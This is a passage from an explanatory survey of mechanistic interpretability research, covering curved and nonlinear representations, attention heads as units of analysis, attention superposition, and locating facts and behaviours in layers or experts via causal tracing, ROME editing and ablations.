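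The six dimensions affect the model's behaviour. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Within those six dimensions only, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the dimensions made the model's predictions substantially worse only where the next token was a line break.

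One reason for the curve is that it can keep neighbouring counts distinct without very long vectors. On a straight line with equal steps from zero, the vector for 150 characters would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for one character.

Curvature also helps the model compare the count i with the line width k. If the model stored each as a multiple of a fixed vector, their dot product would be proportional to i × k, which grows with both numbers and has no peak where they match. If both lie on a circle, at angles θᵢ and θₖ, the dot product is

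cos(θᵢ − θₖ)

which is largest when they match. Rotating one of the circles moves the peak to a chosen distance before the end of the line. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Claude 3.5 Haiku has attention heads that make this kind of comparison.

At the end of the computation, a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't, because the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. On real text, a boundary that Gurnee and colleagues derived from average activations predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

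Looking at one direction at a time still helps here. A sparse dictionary contained ten features for the character count, each active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and together they reconstructed the curve well. Gurnee and colleagues had made little progress with probes and patching until these features led them to the curve. They object to stopping at the features because ten overlapping pieces make a simple object look complicated, which they call a "complexity tax". T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar features in openly available models. It also reports that automatically generated labels often miss what such features do in counting.

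### Directions that work nearby

A short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, which helps explain why directions are useful even where the strong hypothesis fails. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes activations this way. At each point, some directions belong to linear concepts and stay fixed, while others run along curved concepts and change from point to point. A steering vector that follows a curve at one point may therefore leave the curve if a researcher takes a larger step or applies the vector at another point.

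In Llama, the days of the week form a circle, both in the activations and in the model's output behaviour. *Manifold steering*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares paths that follow this circle with straight paths between days, which cut across it.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) points out that one direction can separate classes even when the data lie on a curve. In other cases, the separating direction rotates as the represented quantity changes, so a probe needs at least two dimensions. One direction may be enough for some uses of numbers. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) cites evidence that language models compare numbers using straight directions, although they represent the numbers on curves. The role of the remaining curvature still needs to be explained.

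### Codes that depend on size

Circles and character counts occupy subspaces that a linear method can isolate, but Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that doesn't, which they describe in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. A GRU reads tokens one at a time and carries a single vector forward, so that vector has to hold the whole sequence before the network starts to repeat it.

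The smallest networks distinguished positions by scale. In a simplified version, if E(b) is the vector for token b, the network stores the sequence b, d, a as

E(b) + 0.1 · E(d) + 0.01 · E(a)

Changing the second token from d to c adds 0.1 · (E(c) − E(d)) to the representation. No direction isolates the second position, because any direction that responds to a token in the second position responds ten times as strongly to the same token in the first. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because reading the smaller layers requires first peeling off the larger ones.

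They compared three ways of editing the stored sequence. For the first, they looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, and for the second, a separate one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third used the onion code, with learned scales. The table gives the share of edits that made the network output the intended sequence.

| Size of the vector | Repeats correctly without edits | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion code |
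|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

At size 48, a search for linear subspaces would suggest that the network had not stored the tokens by position, although it repeated 95% of the sequences correctly. Larger networks developed linear subspaces, perhaps because they had room for them.

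The experiment disproves the strong hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks, but it used tiny recurrent networks on an artificial task, so it is not evidence that large transformers use onion codes. Layer normalisation alone would not rule out such codes, because dividing a whole vector by one number preserves the relative sizes of the code's layers.

### Why researchers cannot simply allow any shape

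*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that an analysis can become meaningless if it accommodates these exceptions by dropping the restriction to directions and allowing concepts of any shape.

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. For the IOI task, one proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the answer. The researcher trains a reversible map from the network's activations to new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to the variable. The researcher then swaps those coordinates between two prompts, maps the result back into an activation, and runs the rest of the network. If the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts, the researcher concludes that the network implements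 the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The proof relies mainly on two of these conditions. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, so the map can recover the whole input and calculate any value the algorithm uses. Every possible output must also be reachable from some activation in each layer, so the map can select an activation that gives the required answer. The map can therefore do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

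Sutter and colleagues found this in practice when they tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using small neural networks as maps. The match reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map achieved a nearly perfect match throughout training.

With linear maps, the match followed the model's own accuracy more closely and became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained. This is some evidence that the trained model represents the name pattern linearly. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards that reading but cannot justify it formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

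The theorem shows that researchers need some restriction on the map, and linearity is one option, but the theorem does not show that models represent concepts linearly. Requiring a linear map is also less strict than requiring one direction per concept, because a linear map can assign several coordinates to a variable. The linearity requirement therefore allows a circle of weekdays but not an onion code.

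Requiring success on new inputs could be another restriction. When Sutter and colleagues tested a nonlinear map on names missing from its training data, the match was poor, which suggests that the map had memorised names instead of finding a general pattern. The number circles in Llama 3.1 8B passed a harder test, in which Feucht and colleagues fitted their probes only to addition prompts, then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which suggests that these features alone may not fully control the later computation.

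## Treating an attention head as one unit

A transformer doesn't have to keep each job in one attention head. Training only rewards the model for predicting text, and a layer adds its heads' outputs together before any later component uses them. Still, it seems natural to list the heads and give each one a job, as Wang and colleagues did for the IOI task, because each head has its own weights and attention pattern. Heads are also part of the transformer's design, whereas researchers have to search for directions.

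The assumption can fail because one head may do several unrelated jobs, like a polysemantic neuron, or because a layer may divide one job among several heads, none of which does anything recognisable alone. Researchers use the term attention superposition for a layer that fits in more jobs than it has heads by letting the jobs overlap. They describe the jobs as attention units, each with one rule for where to read and one for what to copy.

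### Five attention units in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model that shows how such an overlap could work. The researchers first built five attention units, each with a fixed random OV matrix Wₖ. For every training example they generated a random residual stream and a random attention pattern Aₖ for each unit. The matrices and patterns were sparse, meaning that most of their entries were zero. The correct output was the sum of the five units' outputs, with negative numbers set to zero (an operation called ReLU):

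ReLU(A₁W₁ + A₂W₂ + … + A₅W₅)

Here AₖWₖ stands for reading with pattern Aₖ and copying through Wₖ.

A second model had to reproduce this output with only two heads. It received the five patterns and learned how to mix them into two, and it had to mix the OV matrices in the same proportions. If unit k contributes to the two heads in the proportions mₖ = (m₁ₖ, m₂ₖ), the heads' combined output before the ReLU is

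Σₖ Σₗ (mₖ · mₗ) AₖWₗ

The terms with k = l are the five units that the model should reproduce. Every other term is interference, in which the model reads with one unit's pattern but copies with another's matrix. Two units do not interfere if their proportions are perpendicular, but a plane can contain only two mutually perpendicular directions. Five directions of length one, spaced evenly around a circle, have dot products of 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between the other pairs.

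The trained model arranged the five units much as an earlier toy model had arranged features in superposition. This tended not to happen when the OV matrices were dense. One likely reason is that a wrong copy through a sparse matrix changes only a few numbers, and the ReLU removes some of those. Someone who examined only one of the two heads would find blended patterns and matrices, although the layer as a whole does five simple things.

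The toy model shows that attention superposition is possible, but not that language models use it. The toy model was also given its attention patterns, whereas a real head computes its pattern from queries and keys.

Two heads can also share a computation without superposition. In an earlier toy task, a model had to predict 4 after the token 1, and 5 after the token 2, but only if a 0 had appeared before them. A single head can't do this by reading from the 0. As *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains, the OV circuit has access only to the token it reads from, so it would copy the same information whether the current token was 1 or 2.

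Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) worked out a solution with two heads. One head always reads the current token and predicts the matching answer. If there is a 0, the other head reads from it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it reads the current token and writes the negative of the first head's output, which cancels the prediction. Trained models divided the work less neatly. Still, once the researchers understood the algorithm, they were no longer certain that the example counted as superposition. Heads that look meaningless individually may be parts of an algorithm that nobody has worked out yet.

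### One head, several jobs

The clearest example of a head with several functions comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool for inspecting heads across a broad sample of text. They used it on an early head that Gurnee and colleagues had already studied because it helps the model compute line width. To do this, the head attends from one newline to a previous one.

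On ordinary text, the same head also does two other things: it joins the parts of years and the parts of long words. The tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit remainder, and in "1776" the head attends from "776" back to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" back to "interpret".

Behaviours that look different to a person might still involve similar queries and keys. Luger and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, on the head's queries, keys and outputs. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each analysis. These behaviours also covered most of the examples the researchers browsed. A more direct test would be to find three smaller heads, one for each behaviour, that together reproduce the original, but they have not done this.

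Knowing which functions a head performs is not enough to predict when it will perform them. When Luger and colleagues changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Nothing in the attention patterns or the features involved had suggested this limit.

Unlike a neuron, a head can do several jobs without superposition. A neuron always writes a multiple of one fixed vector, so later components need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish its meanings. A head in GPT-2 small can write in up to 64 dimensions, so it can use a different direction for each job, and the head's output alone is enough to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head works this way or also shares its jobs with other heads.

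Researchers can also describe a head too narrowly. Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was known for selecting the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but the ordinary text that activated it most strongly contained no such questions. In the principal component analysis, its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, with no sign of separate functions.

Luger and colleagues next broke the head's attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. In a multiple-choice question, the main pair was "about to answer" at the query position and "correct answer" at the key position. Sentiment classification and dialogue involved different pairs, but in each case the key feature marked some content as relevant and the query feature indicated that the model was about to produce matching content. The head then copied that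 content.

The head's weights support a single description, because its key weights map features for different kinds of relevant content close together, even though those features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that answer selection is one case of a more general job, helping the model repeat earlier context. They are not fully convinced, because they checked only a few examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

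Prompts designed around one hypothesis can make a head look simpler than it is. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, a third head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's weights reversed a similarity in the residual stream, where countries and their own cities had an average cosine of +0.17. The corresponding queries and keys averaged −0.47. Many examples from ordinary text did not clearly fit this pattern. In one, the head attended to the word "a" because an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that word's position.

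### Splitting a head into singular directions

If a head uses different directions for different jobs, a researcher might separate the jobs by separating the directions. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, did this in GPT-2 small with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads along one direction and writes along another, with a strength σ. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. Ahmad and colleagues applied this decomposition to the QK and OV matrices of every head, and to the MLP matrices. They gave each part a mask value between 0 and 1, then trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few parts as possible. A part with a low mask value took its activations from an altered prompt instead of the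 real one if it was in an OV or MLP matrix, and was removed if it was in a QK matrix.

On the IOI task, the trained masks kept about 9% of the parts. Accuracy on Ahmad and colleagues' prompts fell from 79% to 70%, and the masked model's exact-match score was 0.77. The exact-match score was 0.86 on a gendered-pronoun task but 0.33 on the greater-than task, so a small set of directions did not always preserve the model's answers.

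Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 6 in layer 9, one of the name movers. One of its directions responded 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of a sequence as to later ones. Another separated names (average activation +3.52) from words for actions, such as "gave" (average −4.44). A third responded to names, often more strongly at the first mention. The label "name mover" thus describes what the head contributes to one task but omits some of what it computes.

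However, the three directions may not correspond to three separate functions. The decomposition divides any matrix into perpendicular parts, whether or not the model uses them separately, and a head that copies many different words needs many directions for that one function. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) also argues that if the vectors a head detects are only nearly perpendicular, each is more likely to correspond to a combination of a few singular directions than to a single one. Using nearly perpendicular vectors would let a head detect more concepts than it has dimensions. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for equating directions with functions, and they tested only GPT-2 small.

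### One job, several heads

Researchers looking for functions that span several heads need a method that doesn't assign each function to one head in advance. Anthropic's *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, April 2025) describes such a method, the multi-token transcoder, which extends the ordinary transcoder from MLPs to attention layers.

Each feature in a multi-token transcoder works in three steps. An encoder reads the residual stream at every position j and calculates the feature's activation there, fⱼ. The transcoder then moves these activations to other positions, using a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns:

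gᵢ = Σⱼ (Σₕ ℓₕ Aʰᵢⱼ) fⱼ

Here Aʰᵢⱼ is head h's attention from position i to position j, and ℓₕ is this feature's weight for head h. A decoder then multiplies a fixed vector by gᵢ and adds the result to the output at position i. Training adjusts the encoders, decoders and weights ℓ to reproduce the original layer's output with few active features.

The weights ℓ offer a test for attention superposition. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, then trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret, because they more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

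Jermyn and colleagues call this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. Some improvement would be likely even without superposition, because a feature that can mix several patterns has more freedom than one tied to a single pattern. The single-head features were harder to interpret, which is separate evidence, although it rests on the researchers' inspection. The researchers also found signs that attention features are shared across layers.

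Because a multi-token transcoder borrows its attention patterns from the original heads, it cannot explain why the model attends where it does. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, learns new patterns instead. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads and trained them to predict the layer's output. Each small head has a full-sized QK circuit but can write in only one direction. Its activation at position i is

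zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

where w is the one direction that it reads. At each token, only the heads with the largest activations contribute. For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues used about 6,000 small heads per layer, with 64 active at once, in place of the original 12. For Llama 3.1 8B they used about 32,000, with 128 active, in place of 32. To save computation, the small heads share QK weights in groups, so they are not fully independent.

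He et al. then calculated how much each original head contributed to each small learned unit. They state in the main text that about 25% of the units span several original heads. In the appendix, they report a higher figure for Pythia-160M, where they count how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of a unit. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. The share of units that span several heads therefore depends on the threshold and isn't a fixed property of the model.

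Lorsa can reveal a division of labour that a list of the original heads would miss. When Llama 3.1 8B processes "36+62=", three Lorsa units carry information about the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Three more units identify 62 in the same way. These units are in layers 15 and 16, shortly before the MLP in which Feucht and colleagues located the addition.

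Both methods imitate a layer's output, so they might divide the computation differently from the model itself. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) instead divides up the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, as in singular value decomposition, but doesn't require the parts to be perpendicular. Training favours sets of parts in which only a few matter for any given input. The others must be removable in any combination, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

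The parts of the query and key matrices usually spanned several heads. For example, head 1 in layer 1 looks like a standard previous-token head and gives about 60% of its attention to the preceding token, but other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one part of the layer's query matrix, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query parts had no distinguishable effect on this attention, so one mechanism controlled it in several heads.

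Head 1 also attends to earlier punctuation and line breaks by combining the same query part with a different key part. It therefore has at least two functions, and it shares both with other heads. The heads seem to copy largely different information from recent tokens, though Bushnaq and colleagues describe the evidence for this as weak.

Even so, a month after that work first appeared, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had "no confirmed example" of attention superposition in a real language model. They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when a researcher views several together. The previous-token mechanism doesn't meet that stricter standard, because head 1 is partly understandable alone. The evidence that heads share work is fairly good, but it doesn't yet include such an example in a large model.

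### When only the sum matters

A head that looks meaningless in a language model might have several jobs or do part of a shared job, or the researcher's method might have failed to identify what it does. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, avoids this uncertainty by training transformers on artificial data for which the correct computation is known from theory. Several hidden factors generate each sequence, and the model has to update its estimate of each factor independently. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had found that transformers trained on such data represent the factors in perpendicular subspaces, which might suggest that each factor also has its own heads.

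*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports that this need not happen. The theory fixes the heads' total contribution to each factor, but not how the heads divide it. Suppose the correct update adds 0.5 times the value at the previous token and 0.25 times the value at the token before that. One head could do this by splitting its attention 2/3 to 1/3 and multiplying what it reads by 0.75. Two heads could produce the same result with different patterns:

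1 × (0.6, 0.4) − 0.25 × (0.4, 0.6) = (0.5, 0.25)

The second head attends mostly to the more distant token and subtracts what it reads. Its purpose is hard to infer from its attention pattern alone, but the heads' outputs add up to exactly the right result.

In the trained transformers, some heads specialised in one factor, some combined to handle one factor, and some contributed to several. Which of these happened depended on the process that generated the data, the number of heads available and the course of training. The paper introduces effective subspace attention to recover the part that theory does determine. This measure combines, across heads, each head's attention pattern with the effect of its OV circuit on one factor's subspace. In the example above, it would recover the weights 0.5 and 0.25 from either arrangement. The calculation requires knowing the relevant subspaces, which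 researchers have to find first in an ordinary language model.

### Testing a head's role on another prompt

Researchers often assign a role to a head because removing it damages a behaviour and its activation contains relevant information. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests how well this evidence supports such claims. If a head's role is to select addition, for example, copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should push the model towards adding.

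Quirke studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The study applied four tests. The necessity test checks whether removing a head damages the behaviour, and the decodability test checks whether a linear probe can read the task from the head's activation. The same-prompt repair test checks whether restoring the original activation undoes the damage from removing the head. The transfer test checks whether the activation carries the computation into another prompt.

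For time arithmetic in Qwen, removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of prompt was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, this head would be a good candidate for the component that selects the operation.

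Copying the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying it from a control prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338. The control showed that the head was carrying general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add that the first result alone could have suggested.

The other tested heads did no better. The table shows six that passed the first three tests.

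| Model and prompts | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Effect of the transfer on the other operation's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 82% | +1.209, but +1.338 for the control |
| Llama, digits | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons (layer 8) | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons (layer 6) | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 95% | Controls had a similar effect |

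Some heads may still carry a reusable computation despite these failures. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, and did not test whether groups of heads and MLPs carry the computation jointly. The method detected a known task vector in Qwen only when the prompt left the task unspecified, in which case the vector raised success on comparisons from 27% to 80%. The same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite, so the heads' failure to override an instruction could partly reflect a limit of the method.

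The result still limits what ablation and probing can show. They can establish that a head matters for addition prompts and contains information about addition, but the claim that the head selects addition is stronger and needs a separate test.

### Where the head is a useful unit

Analysis by heads works best for induction heads. In text of the form A B … A, an induction head at the second A reads from the earlier B and predicts that B will follow again. Luger and colleagues found induction heads throughout Claude 3.5 Haiku and easily traced their attention patterns to the features involved. Heads in early layers often matched exact tokens, while those in the middle layers also matched related words, such as translations, antonyms, or "aunt" and "uncle".

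One head did the same with rhymes. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", at the end of "gleam" it attended to the line break after "dream", and so predicted another line break. Its QK circuit matched the vowel sound, and its OV circuit copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

Methods that allow a function to span several heads also support the label "induction head". The induction features in Jermyn et al.'s transcoders relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction. He et al. describe induction as mostly done by single heads, although one Lorsa unit, which predicts a repeated "you", drew almost equally on two heads in Pythia-160M. Both were induction heads, so labelling each one that way would not have been misleading.

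Smaller units may even make explanations of induction worse. Each Lorsa unit can write in only one direction, so the method produces separate induction units for "you", "ve", surnames and abbreviations. Luger and colleagues suggest that such behaviours may be easier to understand as a whole. It is shorter to say that one head copies whatever followed the current token last time than to list everything the head can copy.

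## Assigning a fact or a behaviour to a layer

Researchers also attribute functions to whole layers, which leaves even fewer components to search. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 1,200 attention heads but only 48 layers. A claim such as "this model stores facts in its middle layers" also suggests where to change the model. However, the residual stream gives reason to doubt such claims, because each layer adds its output to those of earlier layers, and later layers receive only the total.

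### Causal tracing

The best-known claim of this kind concerns factual recall. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL retrieves the fact that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record its activations.
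2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, but put back a recorded activation at one chosen token and layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of the right answer that it recovers:

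IE = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

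None of these scores isolates one layer. The residual stream after layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers wrote at that position. The scores for MLP and attention outputs come from restoring a window of several adjacent layers, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. With a window of ten, the score for layer 15 comes from restoring roughly layers 10 to 19 together.

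Meng and colleagues proposed that the outputs of the middle MLPs accumulate, and conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact. One of their tests also showed that the layers depend on each other. Restoring an early residual stream lost its effect when they held the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values, so the early layers had helped only by supplying input to the later MLPs.

### Locating a fact and editing it

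To test their account, Meng and colleagues changed the model's weights with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the second matrix in an MLP, W, as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers take a key k that represents the Space Needle and search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". They then replace W with a new matrix Ŵ that satisfies

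Ŵk = v

while disturbing the other stored associations as little as possible. After such edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in practically every test prompt and in 96.4% of paraphrases. The edits generalised best in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm the tracing results.

That agreement held for averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested it on 652 individual facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, by comparing the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, although edits to layers 4 to 9 could change them. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing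 results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. These high scores cannot explain the whole result, because Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

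Hase and colleagues defend tracing by arguing that locating and editing are different problems. Tracing measures where a model carries information while it processes a prompt, whereas editing requires a place where new weights will change the answer. An edit to one layer might produce a strong enough signal to override what five or ten other layers contribute. They summarise this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", but they find it puzzling because arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

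The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case that Meng and colleagues made with ROME. If an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, a successful edit is poor evidence that the layer stores it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) later examined how strong such evidence is.

### Removing one head, one layer or five layers

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied larger models and an error that occurs at one identifiable token. When language models calculate determinants or integrate by parts, they sometimes get one plus or minus sign wrong and everything else right. One such mistake made Qwen 2.5 72B answer 323 instead of 83. Agarwal and colleagues gave each model its own solution up to just before the wrong sign and measured that sign's lead, which is its logit minus the opposite sign's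 logit.

They used part of the data to select five MLP layers in each model that seemed to write the sign, then tested removals on new errors. They removed heads one at a time, by zero or mean ablation. From the MLP layers, they removed only the output's component along the sign direction, which runs from plus to minus, both in one layer at a time and in all five together. The table shows the average change in the wrong sign's lead, in logits. An asterisk marks head results that come from the selection data because there was no later test.

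| Model and task | Most influential head | Most influential MLP layer | All five layers | Average of 40 random sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, determinants | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, integration | not tested | −3.46 | −7.09 | −0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, determinants | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, integration | −0.12* | −0.46 | −0.98 | −0.11 |
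| Gemma 3 27B, determinants | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B, integration | −0.45 | −0.63 | −0.91 | +0.03 |
| Mistral Small 24B, determinants | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Mistral Small 24B, integration | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Phi-4 14B, determinants | −0.46* | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 |
| Phi-4 14B, integration | −0.23* | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, removing the sign direction from all five layers cut the lead by 0.9 to 7.1 logits, always more than removing it from the best single layer did. The Qwen result for integration is weak because it rests on only 26 errors and the same removal did not beat random sets on the selection data.

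Agarwal and colleagues conclude that removing any single head lowers the lead by at most 0.46 logits, but in their selection data for integration problems in Gemma, removing one head lowered it by 1.01 and removing another raised it by 1.36. They therefore removed all the heads that favoured the wrong sign at once. On new problems, this lowered the lead by 0.80, nearly as much as the 0.91 from the five MLP layers. Direct logit attribution had given these heads scores near zero because they act through later MLPs.

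Llama is a different kind of exception because layers 77, 78 and 79 each have a strong effect on their own. On integration problems, layer 79 alone lowered the lead by 3.46 logits and layer 78 alone by 2.62. These two effects add up to 6.08 logits, compared with 7.09 for all five layers, so the larger joint effect could come mostly from adding the individual effects.

The evidence of redundancy is better in Qwen. On determinants, removing the strongest layer alone had an effect of 0.46 logits and removing the next strongest had an effect of 0.42, so the separate effects of the five layers add up to at most 2.14. Removing all five together had an effect of 2.52 logits, so part of it appeared only when they were removed jointly. Agarwal and colleagues attribute such gaps to several layers writing the same sign, with the rest compensating when one is removed.

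Averaging out the selected layers had little effect in Mistral and Phi. On determinants in Phi, random sets of five layers lowered the lead by 2.70 logits on average, far more than the selected set did. Even averaging out the fifteen MLP layers with the highest direct logit attribution lowered it by only 1.34, when the lead was typically 17.8. Layers can therefore score highly on direct logit attribution without being the ones the sign depends on.

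### A window of four layers

Khan, Akhil and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, found a more compact mechanism in Laya, a 28-layer model with 421 million parameters that chooses among written options. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model computes the option's score. When Khan and colleagues moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a version of Laya they had fine-tuned still followed the name on 66.9% of 320 questions.

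They then blocked attention from each marker to the name of its own option. Blocking it in layers 14 to 17, counting from zero, reduced the rate from 66.9% to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names hardly changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. No single layer accounted for the whole drop of 50.7 percentage points, but blocking layer 16 alone produced 41.2 of them. This step therefore depends on a short run of layers, mainly layer 16. It was less concentrated among heads, since removing any one head lowered the rate by at most 8.8 points.

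Whether one layer matters can also depend on the model. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a document had been in its training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding noise to layer 28 lowered the classifier's AUC by only 0.001, and adding it to layers 25 to 31 together lowered the AUC by 0.021. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, noise in layer 6 alone lowered it by 0.300. These figures measure the classifier's performance, not whether the models' answers changed.

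### Facts spread over many experts

Many newer models replace each MLP layer with a mixture of experts, a set of small MLPs from which a router selects a few for each token. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) searched for the experts behind individual facts in GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion). Both models have 128 selectable experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and use eight per token.

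A model may answer a question correctly in some languages but not in others, and the search relied on this. Bandarkar and colleagues asked each question in 12 to 42 languages and looked for experts that the model used more when it answered correctly. They excluded experts that many questions had in common, then disabled the remaining candidates and asked the question again. On average they disabled about 20 experts per question in GLM and 17 in Qwen3, out of roughly 6,000.

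Disabling the experts identified for a question broke 48.0% of GLM's previously correct answers and 35.5% of Qwen3's. Disabling the same number of random experts broke 5.0% and 4.4%, and disabling experts identified for a different question broke 7.3% and 7.4%. Most of the damage was therefore specific to the fact.

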